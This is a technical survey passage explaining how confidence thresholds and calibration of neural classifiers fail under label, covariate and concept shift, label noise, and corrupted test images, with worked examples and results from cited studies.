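A threshold on the top probability can fail after a shift, as a learned deferral rule can, and how badly it fails depends on what has changed. If only the class frequencies have changed, a short formula can correct the probabilities. If the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed, the change may not show in the network's outputs. Wrong training labels can lower or raise the top probability, depending on whether the network learns the label frequencies or memorises individual labels.

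### Label shift

Suppose a hospital trains a two-class classifier on records in which half the patients have a disease, then uses it for general screening, where only 5% do. Sick patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones, so this is label shift. Let $p_k$ be the old frequency of class $k$, $q_k$ the new one, and $w_k = q_k / p_k$. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give the correction that follows from Bayes' rule:

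$$\eta_k^{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{w_k\,\eta_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\eta_j(x)}.$$

Here $w$ is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the disease and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for its absence. A patient whose probability of disease was 0.90 under the old frequencies now has a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.90}{0.1 \times 0.90 + 1.9 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.09}{0.28} \approx 0.32.$$

The uncorrected network still assigns "disease" a probability of 0.90, although the patient is now more likely to be healthy. When it assigns "healthy" a probability of 0.90, that figure is too low, because the true probability has risen to 0.994.

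Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, takes the formula from a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that a special case for logistic regression dates from 1979 or earlier. Credit-risk analysts use the formula to adjust borrowers' default probabilities to a new overall default rate.

Even a classifier that outputs the true class probabilities needs the correction when the class shares change. Podkopaev and Ramdas take two overlapping clouds of points, for which these probabilities are known exactly, and raise the share of class 1 from 50% to 80%. Among points whose original class-1 probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, about half belonged to class 1 before the change, and between 73% and 86% do after it, according to the formula.

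A calibration check that pools all answers can miss this completely. Suppose the disease and its absence are equally easy to recognise. Of 1,000 screening cases with a top probability of 0.90, the network labels 140 as diseased and 860 as healthy. Of these labels, 45 of the diseased and 855 of the healthy are right. In total, 900 answers are right, which matches the top probability. The expected calibration error is zero, and the overall coverage and selective risk are the same as before the shift, yet two-thirds of the disease answers are wrong. If one class is harder to recognise than the other, the overall figures change too.

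Label shift makes the top probability worse at ranking answers by their risk of error, but the usual AUC doesn't show this. Tasche proves that the AUC for separating positives from negatives stays the same under label shift, because in the two-class case the correction is a strictly increasing function of the old probability. Routing, however, compares answers across classes. In the screening example, "disease" at 0.95 has a true probability of 0.50 and "healthy" at 0.60 has one of 0.97, so the top probability ranks them in the wrong order. With a threshold of 0.8, the hospital would accept the "disease" answer and refer the "healthy" one. To keep only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, it would need a threshold of 0.987 for "disease" and could accept every "healthy" answer.

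If the hospital doesn't know the new frequencies, it can estimate them from unlabelled patients. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes a method for this by Saerens and colleagues. The method starts with the old frequencies as its estimate, uses the estimate to correct every patient's probabilities, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

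Correcting the network's probabilities carries over their errors and often enlarges them. For outputs grouped into bins, Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the final error by $2\kappa$ times the error on the old data, plus a term for error in the estimated weights. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is 19 in the screening example. The bound is a worst case, but small differences do grow in this example. Outputs of 0.98 and 0.99 for the disease become 0.72 and 0.84, so a gap of 0.01 grows to 0.12. If an overconfident network outputs 0.99 when the true old probability was 0.90, the formula returns 0.84 instead of 0.32. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) therefore stresses that overconfident outputs need calibrating first.

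### Covariate shift

Covariate shift changes how often each input appears but not the probability of each class given that input, and Tasche calls it "rather benign in principle". Pampari and Ermon (2020) also observe in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that a model that has learned the true class probabilities for every input would be calibrated on both the old and the new data. If a network loses calibration under covariate shift, then it had not learned the true probabilities for some inputs.

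A calibrated network may still miss large differences in accuracy among inputs that share a score, because calibration only concerns their average. Suppose a network gives 0.80 to a group of X-rays, half of them bright and half dark, and is right on 95% of the bright ones and 65% of the dark ones. It is calibrated at that score because its average accuracy is 80%. If a new scanner makes 90% of the group dark, accuracy at the same score drops to 68%. The shift can also change which scores are most reliable. If predictions scored 0.75 are right 75% of the time on both bright and dark images, they were less reliable than those scored 0.80 before the shift but are more reliable after it.

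Pampari and Ermon show this effect using a small network and artificial data. They calibrated the network on the old data by fitting a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies. Among points then given a probability of 0.7–0.8, 70–80% of the old ones were positive, as they should be, but nearly 100% of the new ones were. Calibrating on the old data also made the network's calibration on the new data worse. This network was too cautious about the positive class, whereas the X-ray classifier was too confident, so covariate shift can cause errors in either direction.

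Engineers can correct for the change by weighting each old labelled example by the density ratio, which is how common its input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. In the X-ray example, dark images get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and bright ones 0.2, and the weighted accuracy is the correct 68%. Pampari and Ermon prove that the weighted calibration loss equals the loss on the new data, so engineers can fit a temperature without labelling any new data.

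The method requires every kind of new input to have appeared in the old data, and its estimates become noisier as the two datasets become less alike. Engineers must also estimate the density ratio, which is hard for images. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) describes the problem as "hopeless" if the ratio is unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly.

Multicalibration, which is applied before the shift, requires probabilities to be calibrated both overall and within each of many overlapping groups of inputs. If bright and dark images were separate groups, the network would have to output 0.95 for bright images and 0.65 for dark ones instead of 0.80 for both, and these probabilities would remain correct for any mix of the two. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated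 under covariate shift if the collection of groups is rich enough. A theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) links the guarantee to how closely functions built from that collection can approximate the density ratio. Whoever chooses the groups must still account for the feature that will change, such as brightness, before knowing that it will.

Even if the network outputs the true probabilities, a new mix of inputs can change coverage, as the earlier example of easy and hard inputs showed. It can also change selective risk, which is then the average chance of error among the accepted inputs:

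$$\text{selective risk} = E_{\text{new}}[\,1 - s(X) \mid s(X) \ge t\,].$$

Suppose the network outputs 0.99 on easy inputs, 0.85 on moderate ones and 0.60 on hard ones, and the threshold is 0.8. With 60% easy, 20% moderate and 20% hard inputs, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 4.5%. If the mix changes to 20% easy, 60% moderate and 20% hard, coverage stays at 80% but selective risk rises to 11.5%, even though every probability is still correct.

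Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the operator chose the threshold. A threshold set by Chow's comparison of costs is still optimal, because the rule applies to each input separately, whatever the mix. Selective risk also cannot exceed $1 - t$, or 20% here, because every accepted answer has at least a $t$ chance of being right. But a threshold chosen to keep errors under 5% or to fill a fixed number of reviewers' hours needs resetting. With true probabilities, the operator can do this without new labels by counting the new inputs above each threshold and averaging $1 - s(x)$ over them.

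### Concept shift and the need for new labels

When a medical board revises the criteria for a diagnosis, a fixed network's top probabilities and its coverage at every threshold stay the same. Suppose the network was right 95% of the time when it answered "healthy" at 0.95, but a fifth of the images it correctly called healthy now count as diseased. Its accuracy on these answers falls to 76%, but no statistic computed from its outputs alone changes.

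If the inputs have changed too, unlabelled data can show that something is different but may not show what. Consider a classifier that diagnoses an illness from fever alone. In the old data half the people are ill, and 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a fever, so an answer of "ill" for someone with a fever is right 89% of the time. In the new data, the share of people with a fever has fallen from 45% to 24%. Two explanations fit this equally well:

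| Explanation | Chance that a person with fever is ill | Classifier's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: fever is rarer but means the same | 89% | 84% |
| Label shift: only 20% of people are now ill | 67% | 88% |

With a threshold of 0.85, the system accepts only the fever cases, and its selective risk is 11% under one explanation and 33% under the other. Data from more unlabelled people would make the 24% estimate more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the two explanations.

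Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs cannot calculate an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without an assumption about the shift that determines how the new inputs relate to their labels. Using a version of the fever example with bell-shaped distributions, they show that any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

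The same researchers built a useful estimator from the top probability. It uses old data to find the threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the error rate, then predicts that the new error rate will equal the share of new cases below that threshold. For example, if the old error rate was 10% and 10% of old cases fell below 0.62, then 25% of new cases falling below 0.62 gives a predicted error rate of 25%. Across several collections of shifted data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The top probability therefore often falls when accuracy does on the shifts researchers usually test, but in the medical board example the estimator would predict no change in the error rate.

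Recalibration without new labels has the same limit. Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier on new data, estimating the new class frequencies and predicting the new accuracy are equivalent problems, in that a perfect solution to any one would solve the other two. A method that claims to recalibrate from unlabelled data alone must therefore assume something about the shift, even if its designers do not state the assumption.

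*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many new labels are needed in a related problem, where the classifier returns a list of plausible classes and a threshold for each class determines when to include it. The paper constructs two situations in which the old labelled data and the new unlabelled inputs are identical but the correct thresholds differ. A rule that uses no new labels and is safe in both situations must return needlessly long lists in one of them.

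Labels from the new data make it possible to recover the thresholds. The number needed per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes and with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. Suppose there are ten classes, and each must appear on the list in at least 90% of its own cases, with 95% confidence that this holds for all ten. The procedure then needs at least 57 labels per class before it can set any finite threshold. With fewer labels for a class, it lists that class every time.

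### Inputs far from the training data

Covariate shift can also move inputs into regions where the network had no training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large family of networks gives a high top probability there, where a low one would be preferable.

The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within a region $l$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, with one row of $V^l$ for each class. Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, multiplying $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ drives the top probability to 1:

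$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

The proof follows the points $\alpha x$ along the line from the origin through $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually stays in one of them. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate, and because the rows differ, one logit almost always grows faster than the rest. When one does, its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes whose logits differ by $0.3\alpha$, the top probability is 0.95 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 30$.

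Temperature scaling does not prevent this. Dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the distance at which the input reaches the same confidence. A reject option does not help either, because the top probability eventually passes any threshold below 1. Hein and colleagues contrast this behavior with that of radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from those points, the predicted probability of each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$.

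The condition on the rows is mild, and the researchers can hardly imagine normal training violating it. Requiring unbounded inputs is more restrictive. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far away, and the theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers. It also covers only networks that are linear within each region, which excludes networks with smooth activation functions or the attention layers used in language models.

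Hein and colleagues tested the effect in practice by scaling up images of random noise. The median scaling factor needed to reach a top probability of 99.9% was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still had a top probability above 95% on all four datasets they tried. Top probabilities were less extreme on real but unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test set. Training the network to give low top probabilities on noise images reduced the problem, but the theorem still applies because the network is built from ReLU units.

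### When a network fits the noisy label frequencies

Wrong training labels leave the inputs alone and change what the network learns from them. Let $T_{ij}(x)$ be the chance that an annotator records class $j$ when the correct class of input $x$ is $i$. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, write the probability of each recorded label as

$$\tilde{\eta}_j(x) = \sum_i T_{ij}(x)\,\eta_i(x).$$

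A network that minimises cross-entropy perfectly, with unlimited data, outputs $\tilde{\eta}$ instead of $\eta$. Under uniform noise at rate $\rho$ with $K$ classes, the formula becomes

$$\tilde{\eta}_k = (1-\rho)\,\eta_k + \frac{\rho}{K-1}(1-\eta_k).$$

With ten classes and 30% noise, an answer that is certainly right scores 0.70, and an answer with a true probability of 0.60 scores 0.42 + 0.013, or about 0.43. Both scores are too low, so the network is underconfident when judged against correct labels. But the score increases linearly with $\eta_k$ as long as $\rho$ is below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% here, so the noise doesn't change the order of the answers or worsen error ranking.

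A threshold of 0.8, however, rejects every input, because no input can score above 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.567, the value the formula gives for a true probability of 0.8, restores exactly the original decisions. Engineers may not notice that the threshold needs lowering if their calibration set contains the same noise, because the network is perfectly calibrated against the noisy labels and temperature scaling won't change it.

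Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, prove the same effect in a model with two inputs, $v$ and $-v$, which are equally common and belong to opposite classes. In training, a share $p_+$ of the labels at $v$ and a share $p_-$ of those at $-v$ are wrong. A linear classifier with an intercept can match both frequencies exactly, so with unlimited data its top probability is $1 - p_+$ at $v$ and $1 - p_-$ at $-v$. If the training noise is 30% at $v$ and 10% at $-v$ and the test labels are correct, the classifier's top probabilities are 0.70 and 0.90, and it is always right on both inputs. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore refer every case at $v$, even though the classifier is as reliable there as at $-v$.

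With more than two classes, label noise that depends on the true class can make a classifier give a higher top probability to an answer that is less likely to be correct. Suppose annotators label 40% of huskies "wolf" and make no other mistakes. A clear photograph of a husky then scores 0.60 for "husky" and 0.40 for "wolf". A blurred photograph of a vehicle that has a 75% chance of being a lorry and a 25% chance of being a bus still scores 0.75 for "lorry". A threshold of 0.7 therefore accepts "lorry", which has a 25% chance of being wrong, and rejects "husky", which is certainly right.

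This kind of noise can also change the network's answer. An animal that is a husky with probability 0.70 and a wolf with probability 0.30 scores 0.42 for "husky" and 0.58 for "wolf", so the network answers "wolf" and is right only 30% of the time. The noise therefore makes the network underconfident about clear huskies and overconfident about ambiguous animals like this one.

In a theorem for this ideal fit, Feng and colleagues claim that a network trained on noisy labels without correction has a positive ECE against correct labels. But their proof adds up the absolute gap on each input, while ECE lets gaps of opposite sign cancel at the same confidence. The conclusion holds for uniform noise, where every gap has the same sign. With class-dependent noise, a pooled ECE can understate the miscalibration.

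Results for AUC are more reassuring, but they concern how well scores separate positives from negatives. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) finds that AUC ranks scoring functions in the same order whether it is measured on noisy or clean labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a related result for a restricted form of noise that varies with the input.

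Neither result guarantees that a threshold on the top probability will work. If annotators record 40% of positives as negative, a case that is certain to be positive scores 0.60 for "positive", while a case with a 0.20 probability of being positive scores 0.88 for "negative". Ranking the cases by their score for "positive" still puts them in the right order, but ranking them by top probability puts the first answer, which is certainly right, below the second, which is right 80% of the time.

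### When a network memorises its labels

Large networks can learn every training label by heart, including the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues analyse this limit with an idealised training set that contains every possible input exactly once, each with a single label drawn at random from the noisy frequencies. Minimising the loss then means giving probability 1 to whichever label the annotator happened to record. The top probability is 1 everywhere, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same for all inputs:

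$$\text{ECE} = 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

Under uniform noise, accuracy against correct labels is roughly $(1 - \rho)$ times the average probability of the most likely class. The table compares the two limits for ten classes and 30% uniform noise, with inputs so clear that only one label can be correct.

| | Fits the noisy frequencies | Memorises every label |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.70 | 1.00 |
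| Accuracy against correct labels | 100% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Selective risk at that threshold | No answers kept | 30% |

The two systems have the same ECE, but one refers every case although it is always right, and the other accepts every case although it is often wrong. Moving the threshold fixes the first system but can't help the second, because its scores are all tied and its AUROC is 0.5.

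No real training set contains every possible input, so the theorem does not directly describe a network's behaviour on new photographs. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) provides evidence that the predicted errors also appear on new photographs. Nakkiran and Bansal labelled 30% of the dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. On the test set, the network classified roughly 30% of dogs as cats, and the other classes were unaffected.

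Zhao and colleagues explain that a network that has fitted all its training labels lowers the loss further by scaling up its logits, which also pushes the top probability towards 1 on any new input where one logit leads. They also construct a problem in which two linear classifiers, one trained on $n$ examples and the other on $30n$, are both almost certain about every possible input. With probability at least 0.9, the classifier with more data makes no mistakes, and with the same probability the other is wrong on at least $1/(20n)$ of cases. In practice, training stops while the logits are finite, so scores such as 0.98 and 0.9999 remain distinct and may carry some information about errors.

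Knowing the noise rates exactly does not prevent memorisation. Forward correction, a standard remedy, passes the network's probabilities through $T$ before comparing them with the recorded labels. With an ideal fit, this recovers the true probabilities, so the ECE is zero. When the network fully memorises the labels, it again gives probability 1 to a single class, the one most likely to produce the recorded label. Under uniform noise, that class is the recorded label, so the correction does not help. Feng and colleagues gave the method the exact noise rates, and its accuracy rose early in training, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

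Real networks lie between the two limits, and their position depends heavily on training time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the underconfidence they measured on noisy CIFAR-100 to stopping training before the network had fitted all its labels. Validation accuracy peaked at epoch 61 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), compared with epoch 172 on clean labels. Theory predicts that the noisy-label network's scores will be too low if engineers use the version saved at its peak accuracy, and too high if they train it to the end.

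## Experiments that corrupt the inputs

A network that had learned the true class probabilities for every input would stay calibrated under covariate shift. To measure how far real networks fall short, researchers train a network on clean data and test it, without retraining, on deliberately corrupted copies of the test set. They blur the images, add noise or cover part of the view in graded steps, and record accuracy, ECE and sometimes error ranking at each step. Each corrupted image keeps its original label, so any change in the results comes from the corruption. Many of these tests use ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies corruptions such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression to ImageNet photographs at five severity levels.

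Accuracy almost always falls as the corruption gets more severe. The top probability stays useful for routing if it falls too, and falls further on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Recalibration on clean data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested the plain top probability against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several forms of variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one. They applied 16 corruptions at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, producing 80 corrupted test sets for each. They also used 37 million online advertising records, where the task is to predict whether a user clicks. In these records, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones, because codes in such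 data appear and disappear over time.

The table gives the ECE of four methods across the damaged test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top probability | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
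| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

In this work, temperature scaling lowered ECE on corrupted images compared with no rescaling, but the good calibration seen on clean test data did not last. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the rescaled network's ECE was 0.180 or more. On the advertising data, rescaling made calibration worse than leaving the network alone. Later papers often cite these results as showing that temperature scaling fails under shift. The fitted temperature corrects the network's overconfidence on clean data, but corruption usually adds more, and a single fixed temperature can't adjust for it.

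Ensembles did best on images, and their high-confidence answers were also more accurate, which matters more for a threshold than ECE does. Ovadia and colleagues found that size alone does not explain the gain, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, but they take five times as much compute to run as one.

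Results on clean data were a poor guide to which method would do best on corrupted data. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the clean test set but gave by far the best probabilities when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted.

### Do newer networks hold up better?

Ovadia and colleagues used convolutional networks for their image tests. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families, including two newer designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. ECE on ImageNet-C generally rose with severity, but more slowly for these two families than for the others. Larger models also held up better than smaller ones of the same family, though they tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images. Across families, models that were well calibrated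 on clean images were mostly well calibrated on shifted ones too, a more encouraging result than Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of methods.

For the best model families, accuracy fell much more than ECE rose. Minderer and colleagues therefore asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more to someone who can abstain. They compared a network whose error rate was 0.08 lower with one whose ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

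Part of any change in measured ECE comes from the measurement itself. When a bin holds few cases, its accuracy and confidence differ by chance, and this effect is largest when accuracy is near 50%. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of about 400 ImageNet images each. A perfectly calibrated bin of that size shows an average gap of about 0.012 at 90% accuracy and 0.020 at 50%. Corruption that lowers accuracy to 50% can therefore raise measured ECE a little without making calibration worse. The choice of measure can also change which network looks better calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) varied the brightness of ImageNet photographs by up to 50% in either direction. On one measure of calibration error, a Vision Transformer did better than a ResNet at every brightness, but on another, the better network changed with the brightness.

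Many more recent networks are underconfident on clean images, which can change how corruption affects their calibration. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and three older ones on 19 corruptions. The older models' ECE rose with severity, as in earlier work, but the newer models' ECE fell even though their accuracy fell too.

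Underconfidence on clean images can partly cancel the overconfidence that damage to the images introduces. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images but has an average top probability of 77%. On damaged images, its accuracy drops to 60% and its average top probability to 58%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 because accuracy fell by 26 points and the top probability by only 19. If temperature scaling had first raised the clean average to 86%, the network would probably have been overconfident on the damaged images. Hekler and colleagues found this with EVA, where temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5 compared with no scaling.

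*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports the same reversal for a Vision Transformer at severity 5, where temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.028 to 0.101. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.288 to 0.225 for an older convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Whether recalibration on clean data helps or hurts under corruption therefore depends partly on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident before recalibration.

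Architecture alone does not explain whether calibration holds up on damaged images. Hekler and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer of the same size and grouped it with the older models, whose calibration worsened with damage. The difference probably lies in how the networks were trained. Hekler and colleagues also retrained several networks on a much smaller dataset of skin lesion photographs, then damaged the test images. Calibration error rose along with classification error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar images.

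### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Most of this work measures calibration, which does not determine how well a score ranks errors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both calibration and error ranking on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a simple linear classifier on its features, a common way of using such encoders. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from ordinary photographs. The last was a baseline with random filters.

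The researchers used four classification datasets with 10 to 45 classes and damaged the test images in three ways, each at five severities:

- Artificial cloud and shadow covered from about 20% of the pixels to all of them.
- Sensor noise imitated the random errors of a camera's detector.
- Motion blur averaged neighbouring pixels along a horizontal line, from 3 pixels wide to 21.

The satellite and general-purpose encoders were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean images. When the images were corrupted, ECE rose much more for the satellite encoders than for the general-purpose ones.

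| Test images | Mean accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

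Nearly all of this error was overconfidence, so adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of the average top probability. Across all 16 encoders, it was around 0.88 on clean images, 0.69 at cloud severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5. From clean images to severity 5, accuracy fell by 0.69, while the average top probability fell by only about 0.23. Between severities 3 and 5, accuracy more than halved while the average top probability hardly changed.

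Calibration on clean images was almost no help in predicting which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders on clean images and at cloud severity 3, then compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orderings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 for ECE and 0.39 for accuracy. Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, had the highest ECE on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). These results contradict the hopeful pattern in Minderer and colleagues' study, although 16 encoders are too few to estimate any single value of $\tau$ precisely.

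### Attempts to repair the probabilities

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder on 400 clean images and kept it fixed. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the satellite encoders' average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 and the general-purpose encoders' from 0.241 to 0.251. The effect varied by encoder, with ECE falling by 0.066 for the satellite encoder Prithvi and rising by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny. Swin-Tiny's result would be expected if its classifier was underconfident on clean images, like the classifiers that Hekler and colleagues describe.

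Even a temperature chosen for cloudy images would do little to improve routing, because temperature scaling changes the order of the scores only slightly. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) argues, for two models that answer questions about degraded images, that rescaling redistributes probability but can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original scores don't. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme example: on a set of questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was almost constant at about 0.999, and rescaling can't rank answers whose scores are all the same.

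Ensembles improved calibration for some encoders. At cloud severity 3, they lowered ECE by an average of 0.039 for the satellite encoders and 0.007 for the general-purpose ones, but most of the error remained. At severity 5, Prithvi's ensemble was worse calibrated than its single classifier. These ensembles were much weaker than those tested by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained ten complete networks separately. Each satellite ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on the same frozen features, so if cloud distorted the features, all five received the same distorted input. The results therefore don't show that full ensembles fail under cloud.

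Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which combines many functions that could fit the training data and gives lower confidence where they disagree. It was about as accurate as the linear classifier and roughly halved ECE under severe cloud, but it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lowering confidence on every image would produce the same pattern without better separating wrong predictions from right ones. The Gaussian process was hard to fit, and the researchers had to change its settings before they trusted the results. In Ovadia and colleagues' earlier trial on CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better than other last-layer methods, which did worse than the plain top probability on damaged images.

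TrustMix, Ziomek and colleagues' own method, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data, which the top probability doesn't capture. As that distance grows, it moves the prediction towards a cautious default. The researchers fitted it only on clean images, relying on some being more unusual than others. For the Vision Transformer, ECE was 0.018 on clean ImageNet photographs and 0.021 at severity 5. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, ECE was still 0.192, not clearly better than the 0.225 for temperature scaling. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show whether the adjusted scores rank errors better.

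### Why dropping the least confident 10% stopped helping

Lehmann and colleagues tested routing by dropping the 10% of answers with the lowest top probability and measuring how much accuracy rose on the rest. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. They conclude that abstaining when confidence is low cannot avoid confident errors under shift.

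The oracle ceiling shows that some of this decline was unavoidable. At 90% coverage, a classifier with accuracy $a$ can reach at most $a/0.9$, so the gain cannot exceed

$$\frac{a}{0.9} - a = \frac{a}{9}.$$

At severity 5, where accuracy is 0.15, even a perfect ranking would raise accuracy by only 0.017, because 85% of the answers are wrong and the system may drop only 10%. A gain near zero is therefore weak evidence about the ranking. At severity 3 the limit is 0.038, which makes a good score slightly easier to detect. To reach 80% accuracy on the answers it keeps at severity 5, the system would have to abstain on at least 81% of cases.

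Excess AURC is more informative here because it accounts for every coverage level, including the low ones where a good score could still separate the few correct predictions from the rest. Under cloud corruption, it rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. Under motion blur, it rose from 0.045 at severity 1 to 0.148 at severity 5.

But excess AURC also depends on accuracy. A random ranking has the same selective risk at every coverage, namely the error rate $1-a$. Subtracting the area for a perfect ranking, which is approximately $(1-a) + a\ln a$, gives the excess AURC of a random ranking:

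$$(1-a) - \bigl[(1-a) + a\ln a\bigr] = -a\ln a.$$

The table compares this value with the measured one.

| | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Measured excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.285 |
| Measured value as a share of random | 26% | 51% | 71% |

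The ranking got worse from severity 3 to severity 5, by more than the small rise in excess AURC suggests, but it was still better than random at both severities. The same calculation for motion blur at severity 5 gives 42%. These shares are rough because they apply the formula to an average accuracy over many encoders and datasets, which makes the top probability look somewhat better than it was.

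The excess AURC of a random ranking peaks at 0.37, when accuracy is also 0.37, and falls on either side. Excess AURC can therefore improve just because accuracy has dropped further below 0.37. This happened under sensor noise, where excess AURC began to fall after severity 2, once mean accuracy had reached 0.29 or less. Lehmann and colleagues rightly treat the fall as an artefact. Perfect ranking is also an unfair standard when cloud hides the whole scene, because any correct predictions are then correct only by chance. AUROC would be useful to report alongside excess AURC, since a random ranking scores 0.5 at any accuracy.

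The best evidence for Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion is their count of confident mistakes on damaged images. They counted images whose features had moved by more than the median distance but which still received a wrong answer with a top probability above 0.9. These made up 14% of test images for the satellite encoders and 6% for the general-purpose ones. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these, and perhaps other errors on images whose features had moved less. So although the top probability retained some ranking information, a threshold that worked on clean images would have let through many errors.

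### Features that barely move

Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite encoders stay overconfident because their features change too little when the image changes. The linear classifier's only input is these features, so if they stay nearly the same, its top probability does too.

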